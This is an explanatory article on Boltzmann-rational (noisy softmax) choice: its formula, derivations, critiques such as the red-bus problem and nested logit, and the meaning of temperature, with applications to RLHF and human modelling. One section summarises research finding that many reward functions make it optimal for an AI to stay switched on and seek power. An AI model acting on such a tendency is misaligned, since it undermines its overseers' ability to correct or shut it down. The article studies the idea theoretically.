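# Boltzmann-rational agents and what noisy choice implies for AI safety

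## What is a Boltzmann-rational agent?

A Boltzmann-rational agent is an idealised decision-maker that chooses randomly among its options but is more likely to choose better ones. The probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with how good the agent expects it to be, and a single number, the temperature, sets how strongly that expectation affects the choice. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use the model to describe agents that usually do what they judge best but sometimes make mistakes. AI safety researchers apply it both to AI systems and to the people whose wishes those systems have to infer.

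In decision theory, a utility function gives every outcome, or way things can end up, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Most options have uncertain outcomes, so each amounts to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. On the orthodox view, the walker should take the umbrella because 5 is more than 4. An agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser.

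For an agent that acts many times in a row, a state is the situation it is in at a given moment, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish leads to each final outcome with some probability, so a policy also produces a lottery. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call these outcome lotteries, and their Boltzmann-rational agent chooses once among them.

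### The rule and an example

Write EU(x) for the expected utility of an option x, and T for the temperature, which can be any positive number. The agent chooses x with probability

P(x) = exp(EU(x)/T) / Σ exp(EU(c)/T)

where the sum runs over every available option c, including x itself. The numerator gives each option a positive weight. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Many authors write β for 1/T and call it the inverse temperature or the rationality parameter, so a high β means a low temperature.

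Suppose an agent has three options. The first is a fair coin flip between an outcome worth 6 and one worth 0. The second leads with certainty to an outcome worth 2, and the third to one worth 0. The expected utilities are therefore 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the weights are e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to about 28.5. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the probabilities in the middle row below, which don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

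| Temperature | The gamble (expected utility 3) | The sure 2 | The sure 0 | Expected utility the agent gets overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.82 |

The agent averages the prizes before applying the exponential, and this order matters. If it exponentiated the two prizes first and then averaged, the gamble would have a weight of (e⁶ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 202 instead of 20, and the agent would take it 96% of the time at T = 1. Such an agent would be risk-seeking, because the exponential function magnifies large prizes. The Boltzmann-rational agent is equally likely to choose a certain 3 or a coin flip between 6 and 0, so it has the same attitude to risk as the maximiser, even though its choices are noisy.

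The outcome depends on two easily confused sources of chance: the coin, which is part of the world, and the randomness in P(x), which is part of the agent. At T = 1, they combine to give the agent about a 35% chance of getting 6, a 26% chance of 2 and a 39% chance of 0.

### From maximising to picking blindly

As T falls toward zero, the probability of the best option approaches 1 (if several options tie for best, they split that probability equally). As T grows without bound, each of the three options approaches a probability of one third, whatever their utilities. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T, so the maximiser is a limiting case. At any temperature above zero, the agent gives every option a nonzero probability.

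*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critical survey by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), describes the same range in terms of β, from completely random choice at zero to deterministic optimal choice at infinity. β can also be understood through how much expected reward the agent loses to noise. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on learning what people want from what they do, treats a noisy human as someone who settles for an expected reward slightly below the best available. As that shortfall shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. In the example, the best option is worth 3, and the shortfall is about 0.02 at T = 0.25, 0.36 at T = 1 and 1.18 at T = 10. For an agent that picked uniformly at random, the shortfall would be 1.33.

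Calling this agent "rational" is generous, because about once in 28 tries it takes a sure 0 over a gamble worth 3, which is a plain mistake by the orthodox standard. Roboticists often use the more modest phrase "noisily rational", which is probably the better description.

### Which mistakes the agent makes

The noise has a definite structure, which shows up when one divides the probability of one option by that of another. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

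ln( P(x) / P(y) ) = (EU(x) − EU(y)) / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of x against y. It equals the gap in expected utility divided by the temperature, and no other feature of the two options affects it. At T = 1, the odds of the gamble against the sure 2 are about 2.7 to 1, since the gap is 1. Against the sure 0, the gap is 3 and the odds are about 20 to 1. Increasing the gap by T multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), so mistakes that lose more expected utility are rarer.

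Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a standard rule for an agent that errs at a fixed rate, called ε-greedy choice. With probability ε, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one that looks best. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, notes a drawback of this rule: it treats all actions other than the best one alike. The Boltzmann rule instead makes an action less likely the lower its value. At temperature 1, an action whose value is 2 lower than another's is chosen about 14% as often.

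The difference is considerable even with three options. When ε is 0.44, the ε-greedy agent takes the gamble 71% of the time, as the Boltzmann-rational agent does at T = 1. But the ε-greedy agent splits its errors evenly, taking the sure 2 and the sure 0 about 15% of the time each, and loses 0.59 in expected utility on average, against 0.36 for the Boltzmann-rational agent. If the worst option were a catastrophe worth −100, the ε-greedy agent would still take it 15% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational agent would take it with a probability below one in 10⁴⁰.

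Even if the agent is unlikely to pick any particular bad option, it can be likely to pick a bad one when there are many. The probability that it picks something from a set of options is the sum of the probabilities of the options in the set. If the example had 28 options worth 0 instead of one, the agent at T = 1 would pick one of them about half the time.

### Where the name comes from

Ludwig Boltzmann arrived at the distribution in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium. In physics, it gives the probability that a system is in a particular state. That probability is proportional to exp(−energy/kT), where T is physical temperature and k is a constant of nature, so lower-energy states are more likely. Replacing negative energy with utility and absorbing k into T gives the choice rule above. T is still called "temperature" in the choice rule, although it no longer refers to physical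 temperature.

The rule entered the study of choice separately, through the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In 1959 he proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on which other items are available, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every item has some chance of being chosen, this condition implies that each is chosen with probability proportional to a positive score. The Boltzmann rule is the case in which the score is an exponential of utility, though justifying the exponential takes a further argument. Econometricians adopted the same form for choices among a small number of distinct products or services, and in machine learning it is called softmax.

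Well before anyone in AI safety used Boltzmann choice, reinforcement learning researchers used it for exploration. An agent that is still learning has to try actions whose value it doesn't yet know, and random choice is a simple way to make it do so. The "Randomized Strategies" section of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey of the field introduces "Boltzmann exploration" as a slightly more sophisticated alternative to fixed-rate randomness, where a random choice is no more likely to land on a promising action than a hopeless one. The designer adds this randomness deliberately and can lower the temperature as the agent learns.

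Turner and Tadepalli take the term "Boltzmann rationality" from *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), a cognitive science paper on how people infer what someone else is trying to do. Baker and colleagues proposed that an observer has a rough model of how goals lead to actions and uses it in reverse to infer the goals that would explain the actions they see. Real agents take detours, so the model has to allow for inefficient actions. It does this with a "Boltzmann policy", in which the simulated agent favours actions that lead efficiently to its goal, and β controls how often it strays for no apparent reason.

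To test this, the researchers showed people short films of "aliens" moving around obstacles toward one of three lettered goals, and asked which goal was most likely. Each of two experiments had 16 participants. One version of the model assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal and treated every detour as noise. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 at best when people judged the path as it unfolded, and at only 0.60 when they judged an earlier moment in hindsight. A version that kept the noise but also let the alien change its goal reached 0.98 and 0.95. So the paper behind the term contains evidence that people don't treat every departure from the best path as random error.

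Baker and colleagues apply the exponential rule at every step, to the values of the actions available in the current state, whereas Turner and Tadepalli later apply it once, to whole outcome lotteries. The two approaches can produce different behaviour.

### The model's two roles in AI safety

Sometimes the agent modelled as Boltzmann-rational is the AI. Much theoretical work on AI risk concerns perfect maximisers, including the result that, in certain kinds of environment, most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open. Theorists call this power-seeking, which means moving to states from which an agent could achieve many different goals well. In response to the objection that no trained system is a perfect maximiser, Turner and Tadepalli ask which other ways of choosing show the same tendency. They examine Boltzmann-rational agents alongside agents that accept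 anything good enough and agents that minimise utility. They present Boltzmann rationality as one tractable kind of imperfection, and their argument doesn't depend on actual AI systems choosing in exactly this way.

In the other role, the noisy chooser is a human, and an AI system or its developer tries to infer what that human wants. This use is far more common. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Boltzmann rationality is the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe how robots use it to infer a person's goals and predict their movements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers fit a reward function to their choices.

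The log-odds formula is appealing because it lets us use a person's inconsistency to estimate how strongly they prefer one thing to another. If a person prefers one answer to another in 73 comparisons out of 100, the log-odds are about 1, and the model puts the gap in utility between the answers at one unit of temperature. A perfect maximiser would have chosen the better answer all 100 times and revealed only the ranking. The estimate depends on the inconsistency being noise of this form and not a consistent bias.

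Designers can also give an AI system a more detailed model of the human. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that models each person as a mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational deliberation, with a β that may vary between states. Such a robot would have an incentive to bring about states in which people choose with less noise.

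## Why should the probability be exponential in utility?

A rule can favour better options without using an exponential. An agent could pick each option with probability proportional to its expected utility, or to its square, or it could err at a fixed rate like the ε-greedy agent. There are several arguments for the exponential, which start from quite different premises. Each depends on at least one assumption that a reader could reasonably reject.

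### Odds that don't depend on the menu

Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), allows any positive score, including the utility itself. To get the exponential, we also have to assume that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their expected utilities. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) justifies this assumption on the grounds that the zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility changes neither a maximiser's preferences nor the differences between utilities. But it changes a ratio of 3 to 2 between two utilities into 103 to 102, so an agent that chose in proportion to utility would behave differently just because we had relabelled the scale.

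Write f(d) for the odds of one option against another when the first is better by d. Take three options x, y and z, where x is better than y by d₁ and y is better than z by d₂, so that x is better than z by d₁ + d₂. When we multiply the odds of x against y by the odds of y against z, the probability of y cancels:

P(x)/P(y) × P(y)/P(z) = P(x)/P(z)

In terms of f, this is

f(d₁) f(d₂) = f(d₁ + d₂)

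Setting both gaps to 1 gives f(2) = f(1)², and repeating the step gives f(n) = f(1)ⁿ for every whole number n. Fractions follow in the same way, since f(½)² = f(1). We also assume that a better option is always more likely than a worse one. This makes f increasing, so its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else, and f(d) = f(1)^d for every d. If we write f(1) as e^β, then f(d) = exp(βd), and the agent's probabilities are proportional to exp(β·EU). In the earlier example of the gamble, the sure 2 and the sure 0, the odds at T = 1 are e for the gap of 1 and e² for the gap of 2. Their product is e³, the odds for the gap of 3.

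The argument needs a third option because with only two, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the utility gap satisfies the condition. Suppose an agent picks the better of two options with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the gap between them. For a gap of 1 this is 84%, or odds of 5.3 to 1, and for a gap of 2 it is 97.7%, or odds of 43 to 1. The agent can't keep these odds when it faces three options spaced one unit apart, because odds of 5.3 to 1 between neighboring options imply odds of 5.3 squared, or only 28 to 1, between the best and the worst. This conflict doesn't arise if the agent only compares pairs, as people do when they rate a language model's answers. According to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, the classical results for pairs rely on a separate assumption, Luce's Product Rule, which in effect requires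 pairwise odds to multiply as they would have to with a third option.

### A maximiser that misjudges its options

In random utility models, the randomness comes from the agent's judgement. The agent adds an independent error to the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year.

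We can derive the Boltzmann formula by imagining a race between alarm clocks, one for each option. Each option x has its own random waiting time W(x), drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. Then −T ln W(x) has a Gumbel distribution with a spread proportional to T, and the agent picks the option with the largest EU(x) − T ln W(x). Dividing by −T and exponentiating shows that this is also the option with the smallest W(x)·exp(−EU(x)/T), which is the waiting time for a clock that rings at an average rate of exp(EU(x)/T). So the agent picks the option whose clock rings first, and the probability that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

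Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, credit the Gumbel construction to the psychologists Holman and Marley and to the economist Daniel McFadden. Conversely, Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that with at least three options and independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors produce choices that satisfy IIA.

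Pitis gives a small example in which other errors break the condition. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one guess at each option's value from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. Suppose the agent believes that option a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and that option b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The agent chooses a for three of the four equally likely pairs of guesses, so the odds of a against b are 3 to 1. Now add an option c that the agent knows is worth 3. The agent chooses c when its guesses for a and b are 2 and 0, where it previously chose a, so the odds of a against b fall to 2 to 1.

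Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, find no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that the errors are Gumbel. Pitis suggests that Gumbel errors might arise from planning. An agent that plans ahead repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and under suitable conditions the errors in these maxima are approximately Gumbel. Making this argument exact would require justifying the initial noise and tracking how it spreads through the agent's planning.

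The error distribution hardly matters when two options have similar utility. If they differ by T, an agent with Gumbel errors chooses the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with normally distributed errors of the same standard deviation does so 71% of the time. But if they differ by 10T, the first agent chooses the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and the second about once in 57 million. An observer who has only seen choices between similar options can therefore infer little about how often an agent will make a very bad mistake. The tiny probability that the Boltzmann rule gives to a catastrophic option comes from the assumed formula.

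### Paying for precision

The Boltzmann distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one option is certain and ln n when n options are equally likely. Suppose the agent sets the probabilities p(x) to maximise

Σ p(x) EU(x) + T·H(p)

subject to the constraint that they sum to 1. Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

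EU(x) − T ln p(x) − T − λ = 0

so ln p(x) equals EU(x)/T minus a constant that is the same for every option. Exponentiating, and fixing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the Boltzmann rule. This is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave. The value of the objective at the maximum is T ln Σ exp(EU(x)/T), which is the soft value of the set of options.

The mathematics leaves open why an agent would want entropy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, answer that precise choice takes resources. They assume that the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities depend only on p, the probability of the narrower set given the wider one, that they increase as p falls, and that they add up over successive steps. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the resources needed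 must be proportional to −ln p. This is nearly Luce's argument in reverse. Ortega and Braun give the example of a gas molecule in a box. Squeezing the molecule into a fraction p of the original volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p.

In their model, the agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x), which describe what it would do without any deliberation, and pays to move away from them. It maximises

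Σ p(x) EU(x) − T Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/p₀(x) )

The second sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p from p₀. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) exp(EU(x)/T). When the default is uniform, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Otherwise, as T grows, the agent's choice probabilities approach the default p₀ rather than a uniform distribution.

The table compares three ways of choosing in the earlier example, with T = 1 and a uniform default.

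| Way of choosing | Expected utility | Entropy | Expected utility plus entropy | Expected utility minus information cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the gamble | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| Boltzmann rule | 2.64 | 0.71 | 3.35 | 2.25 |
| Pick uniformly at random | 1.67 | 1.10 | 2.77 | 1.67 |

The last two columns differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in every row, so the same distribution scores highest in both. But one column describes an agent that gets a bonus for being unpredictable, while the other describes an agent that would rather always take the gamble but finds it takes too much effort to be that reliable.

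Matějka and McKay derive the rule from the difficulty of learning what the options are worth. Their decision-maker starts with beliefs about the payoffs and can investigate before choosing, but investigating lowers its utility in proportion to the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. One can think of this as losing a fixed amount of utility for each yes-or-no question. It chooses what to ask, then takes the option that looks best given the answers. To an observer who knows the true payoffs vᵢ, the probability that it chooses option i is proportional to Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/T), where T is the utility lost per unit of entropy reduction and Pᵢ⁰ is the probability of choosing i averaged over its initial beliefs about the payoffs. If the decision-maker can't tell the options apart beforehand, the Pᵢ⁰ are all equal and the Boltzmann rule follows. The randomness comes entirely from incomplete information,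 and the decision-maker maximises expected utility throughout.

In these derivations, the exponential follows from Shannon's measure of information, so a different measure can lead to a different rule. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, proved that, for any one set of prior beliefs, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any random utility model with additive errors. Pitis compared Shannon entropy with a family of alternatives, the Tsallis entropies, by fixing the utilities of two options at 1 and 0 and drawing those of the others at random 500 times. The log-odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only under Shannon entropy. Defending the exponential this way therefore requires defending either Shannon's measure or IIA.

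### Why an entropy bonus conflicts with expected utility theory

A maximiser never gains by randomising. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the example, no mixture of the three options is worth more than 3. A maximiser loses nothing by randomising between options that tie for best.

This follows from the Independence axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The axiom requires an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B to keep that preference when each is mixed with a third lottery C, so it must prefer A with probability p and C otherwise to B with probability p and C otherwise. Together with the theory's other axioms, Independence implies that a lottery's utility is the average of its parts' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

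An objective with an entropy bonus violates this. Suppose two options are each worth 3. A coin toss between them should also be worth 3, but at T = 1 the bonus adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and brings the total to 3.69. An agent that took this objective literally would turn down a guaranteed 3.5 to choose at random between two things worth 3.

Matějka and McKay's decision-maker avoids the problem because it always picks the option that looks best given what it has learned. The problem is more pressing in reinforcement learning, where designers often add an entropy bonus for practical reasons, including better exploration and faster learning. Pitis points out that these reasons don't single out the softmax form or explain how a bonus for randomness could be consistent with expected utility theory.

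### Pitis's axioms

Pitis replies that Independence should apply to chance but not to choice. At a chance node, the world determines what happens next, and the value of the lottery is the average of its parts. At a choice node, the agent decides and can still adapt, so having the choice may be worth more than any fixed lottery over the same outcomes. Pitis takes this idea from the economist David Kreps. On this reading, the entropy bonus is the extra value of choosing an action rather than having someone else impose it.

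The formal version restricts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over deterministic plans, in which all the randomness comes from the world. Pitis adds dynamic consistency, which means that the agent ranks two plans with the same first action by what it expects to follow that action. At choice nodes, four further conditions apply:

- Policy IIA: the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values.
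- Value IIA: the probability of an option depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Policy monotonicity: the better of two options always has the higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

The theorem covers agents that discount the future and have at least three actions. Such an agent satisfies all the conditions if and only if there is some positive β for which it follows the Boltzmann rule, its probabilities maximise expected value plus 1/β times entropy, and it values each menu at its soft value. Applying this result at every step of a plan gives the soft Bellman equation, the standard recursion for entropy-seeking agents.

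Policy IIA and policy monotonicity produce the exponential by Luce's argument, and Value IIA produces the entropy bonus. In the example at T = 1, the menu has a soft value of 3.35. Without the sure 2, it would have a soft value of 3.05, so removing that option loses 0.30. The theorem links the two quantities by the formula

P(x) = 1 − exp(−loss/T)

which gives 0.26, and this is indeed how often the agent takes the sure 2. The proof works in the other direction. It builds a menu of three options by adding them in different orders, and the total value has to come out the same each time. Together with the exponential rule for pairs, this leaves only one possible relation between an option's probability and the value lost by removing it.

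Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption" on which much of the result depends. The argument for it is based on coherence. Under Policy IIA, removing either of two equally likely options scales up the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so the two removals have the same effect on choice. Value IIA requires them to have the same effect on value too.

But an agent can follow the Boltzmann rule without valuing its menus this way. Suppose we add a second option worth 0 to the example, at T = 1. The soft value of the menu rises from 3.35 to 3.38. If the agent counts only expected utility, the menu's value falls from 2.64 to 2.55, because the agent has one more way to make a mistake. If it also subtracts an information cost, with a uniform default over the enlarged menu, the value falls from 2.25 to 2.00. The choice probabilities are the same in all three cases, so we can't infer from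 them whether the agent should welcome the extra option. Value IIA assumes an answer.

Pitis offers two substitutes for Value IIA. The first is that improving an option raises the menu's value at a rate equal to the probability of choosing that option. The second is that a menu's value is the highest expected value achievable after subtracting a separate cost for each choice probability. Given the remaining conditions, these substitutes are equivalent to the original set of value axioms, so they make Value IIA easier to understand but don't independently support it.

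Pitis also acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable. This seems to be the main weakness of the reply. Flexibility is useful to an agent that may learn something before it acts, but the entropy bonus doesn't depend on whether there is anything left to learn. Two copies of the same option provide no flexibility, yet at T = 1 the formula still adds 0.69 for having both.

The theorem also doesn't show that a maximiser is making a mistake. A maximiser gives every option below the best a probability of zero, so it violates policy monotonicity, which requires a second-best option to be more likely than the worst one. Someone who sees no point in ever choosing the second-best option can reject that axiom. Pitis treats the choice between the two kinds of agent as a design decision that depends on whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

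### Two buses and ten paraphrases

In 1960, a year after Luce published his theory, the economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection that is now usually told as a story about buses. A traveller is equally likely to take the train or a blue bus. The operator then adds a red bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller doesn't care about. IIA keeps the odds between the train and the blue bus even, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three vehicles gets a probability of one third. It seems far more plausible that the traveller would still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. IIA doesn't allow for what Blavatskyy (2023) calls substitution effects, which here mean that the red bus should take passengers from the blue bus and none from the train.

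Gul and colleagues give a version in which the traveller prefers buses. Offered the train and any one bus, the traveller takes the bus 60% of the time. Offered the train and three buses of different colours, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. The traveller therefore chooses the train less often than the bus in any pair, but more often than any single bus when all four are available. No assignment of Luce scores can reproduce this. With odds of 1.5 to 1 for each bus over the train, Luce's rule implies that the traveller would take one of the three buses 82% of the time, rather than 60%.

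Pitis applies the problem to a language model that chooses among 11 candidate answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the model gives one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time and the distinct answer about 9%. Changing the temperature T doesn't help, because answers of equal value are equally likely at any T. For the distinct answer to be as likely as the ten paraphrases together, its value would have to be higher by T ln 10, or about 2.3T.

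The problem comes partly from how the options are listed. If the modeller had counted the paraphrases as one answer, the split would have been even. An agent's Boltzmann probabilities therefore depend on how the modeller divides up its options, which also matters for claims about power-seeking. There may be no neutral way to divide them. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. They argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, since a traveller who cares about colour would not regard the red and blue buses as the same.

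When options really are distinct, IIA is useful because, as Pitis notes, engineers can add or remove actions without readjusting the odds among the rest. An ε-greedy agent lacks this property. If we add an option worth 4 to the earlier example, the agent becomes equally likely to take the gamble and the sure 2, although neither has changed. To check whether IIA suits a given case, Pitis proposes picking two actions, adding or removing others, and seeing whether the log-odds between the two change.

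### Nested logit

The usual repair is the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in the 1970s. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, or nests. The agent first picks a nest and then picks an option within it, using the Boltzmann rule both times but possibly at different temperatures. Within nest k, the temperature is Tₖ, and the nest as a whole counts as an option worth its soft value

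Sₖ = Tₖ ln Σ exp(EU(x)/Tₖ)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The agent then picks nest k with probability proportional to exp(Sₖ/T).

Suppose we put the ten paraphrases in one nest, with temperature Tₖ inside it and T outside, and the distinct answer in another. If every answer is worth q, the nest of paraphrases has a soft value of q + Tₖ ln 10, and the odds in its favour are 10 raised to the power Tₖ/T. When Tₖ equals T, the odds are 10 to 1 and the paraphrases together get 91%, as before. When Tₖ is half of T, the odds are about 3.2 to 1 and they get 76%. As Tₖ approaches zero, their share approaches 50%, or 5% each. The lower the ratio Tₖ/T, the more an added option takes its probability from similar options rather than from the rest.

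IIA still holds within each nest, but not between options in different nests. The modeller has to decide which options belong together and how strongly, and some options don't fit into a single group. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines, one that flies to two destinations and two that fly to one each. The traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. When only one rival is available, the traveller chooses the larger airline 75% of the time. With all three available, Luce's rule predicts 60%, but a traveller who first settles on a destination and then picks an airline at random would choose the larger one only 50% of the time. Under their alternative, the attribute rule, the chooser first selects an attribute, such as a destination, and then an option that has it. An option can have several attributes, so the groups may overlap.

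Matějka and McKay's model handles duplicates without grouping the options, because the decision-maker's prior beliefs determine which options count as duplicates. In their bus example, the train has a certain payoff of ½, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. If the decision-maker knows that both buses run at the same speed, it treats them as one option and takes a bus half the time overall. If it knows that exactly one bus is fast, it puts all its effort into finding out which and never takes the train.

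This complicates an argument Pitis makes for the Boltzmann rule, that several independent derivations lead to the same formula. The derivations give the same formula for a fixed menu of options that look alike in advance, but they can give different predictions when the menu changes. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding an option always lowers the probability of the existing ones, whereas in Matějka and McKay's model it can make an existing option more likely. A decision-maker who is fairly sure that an option is bad may not bother to check. Adding a high-stakes option can make it worth investigating the situation, and the decision-maker may then discover that the option they had ignored is good.

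## What does the temperature measure?

None of the arguments for the exponential form fixes the size of T. Pitis's axioms, for example, imply only that there is some positive β. This gap comes from how expected utility theory defines utility.

### Temperature needs a utility scale

In expected utility theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences among lotteries. Multiplying the function by a positive number and adding a constant gives another function that represents the same preferences. This is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. A maximiser makes the same choices whichever version we use.

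Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices either, since they depend only on differences in expected utility. Multiplying every utility by a constant does affect them. For example, multiplying by 10 has the same effect as dividing T by 10, because exp(10·EU/T) = exp(EU/(T/10)).

If we multiply all the prizes by 10 in the earlier example of the gamble worth 3, the sure 2 and the sure 0, the preferences stay the same. But if T stays at 1, the odds of choosing the gamble over the middle option go from 2.7 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1. If T also rises to 10, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1. So two agents can rank every pair of lotteries the same way and still behave very differently, and we can't predict a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour from its preferences alone.

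Someone who watches the agent choose can estimate each gap in utility as a multiple of the temperature T, but can't estimate the gap and T separately. An agent with strong preferences and a high temperature can therefore look exactly like one with weak preferences and a low temperature. Pitis concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of reward. The same ambiguity arises when developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so tuning both wastes effort.

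We can fix a scale by picking two outcomes and giving them utilities of 0 and 1. T is then measured as a fraction of the gap between those outcomes. But to say that one person has a lower temperature than another, we have to assume that the gap matters equally to both, and we can't learn this from their preferences among lotteries.

Comparing one agent's temperature across two conditions is easier. Suppose a person picks the better of two options with odds of 9 to 1 when rested and 3 to 1 when tired. The log-odds have halved, since 9 is 3 squared. If the person's utilities are the same in both conditions, T has doubled, whatever scale we use for utility.

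### What the noise could be

Even with a fixed scale, the same T can describe quite different agents. At T = 1, the agent in the example takes the sure 0 about 4% of the time, and there are at least three ways to understand this.

A noisy choice could be a mistake. T then measures how unreliable the agent is, and the agent would do better by its own standards if someone lowered T or corrected its choice. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) take this view in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, treating "cold" players as rational and "hot" ones as irrational. This view only makes sense if the observer has the right utility function for the agent. One of their tests uses the Dictator game, in which one player divides 100 points with another who has to accept the result. They infer temperatures from how much players give away, and report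 that these temperatures predict offers well in a related bargaining game. But a player who gives away 40 points may be generous, and a model that counts only the player's own points can't distinguish generosity from irrationality. The prediction might succeed because the same generosity affects both games.

T could also measure how much utility the agent gives up for each unit of information it processes when deliberating, as in Ortega and Braun's derivation. Taking the sure 0 is still a worse outcome, but the deliberation needed to avoid it more reliably would have used up more utility than it gained. On this reading, T should fall when the agent has more time or can compute more efficiently. If T stays the same, the agent should choose more precisely when the stakes are higher.

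In a variant of this reading, someone sets T on purpose. *The geometry of moral decision making* (Friedrich, 2025) models moral rules as a restraint on the pursuit of expected utility, and the inverse temperature controls how much the restraint counts. When Friedrich applies the model to an authority weighing restrictions on constitutional rights, he leaves this parameter for the legislature or the courts to determine. A high T there would reflect a decision to give the rules more weight, not necessarily an error.

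Finally, the noise could come from gaps in the observer's knowledge. The agent may be a perfect maximiser with reasons the observer can't see. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) mentions a derivation of this kind, in which an unobserved shock to the agent's preferences replaces the error. The mathematics is the same as in the Gumbel derivation, except that the random term is now part of what the agent wants. T then depends on the observer and falls as the observer learns more. On this reading, we can forecast the agent's choices but have no grounds for correcting them. When the agent takes the sure 0, it probably has an unusually strong reason, and overruling it would do harm.

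How well the agent does also depends on the reading. At T = 1, the menu is worth 2.64 if the noise is error, and 2.25 if we also subtract the effort of deliberation. If the noise consists of hidden reasons that average out to zero, the menu is worth its soft value, 3.35, because the agent always gets the option it likes best at the time.

One could try to separate the readings by experiment, for example by giving people more time or recording more of their circumstances. A fitted T usually mixes several causes. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi list imperfect knowledge of the utilities, imprecise perception, cognitive limits and context, and combine them all in a single rationality parameter.

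### What the agent gains from less noise

Some results follow from the formula under any reading, as long as we remember that "utility" means the utility in the exponent. One concerns the expected utility the agent gets overall, which we can write as M = Σ P(x) EU(x). To see how M changes with β, start from

ln P(x) = β·EU(x) − ln Σ exp(β·EU(c))

The derivative of the last term with respect to β is M, so P(x) changes at the rate P(x)(EU(x) − M). Options that are better than the agent's current average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each rate by EU(x) and adding them up gives

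dM/dβ = Σ P(x) EU(x) (EU(x) − M) = Var(EU)

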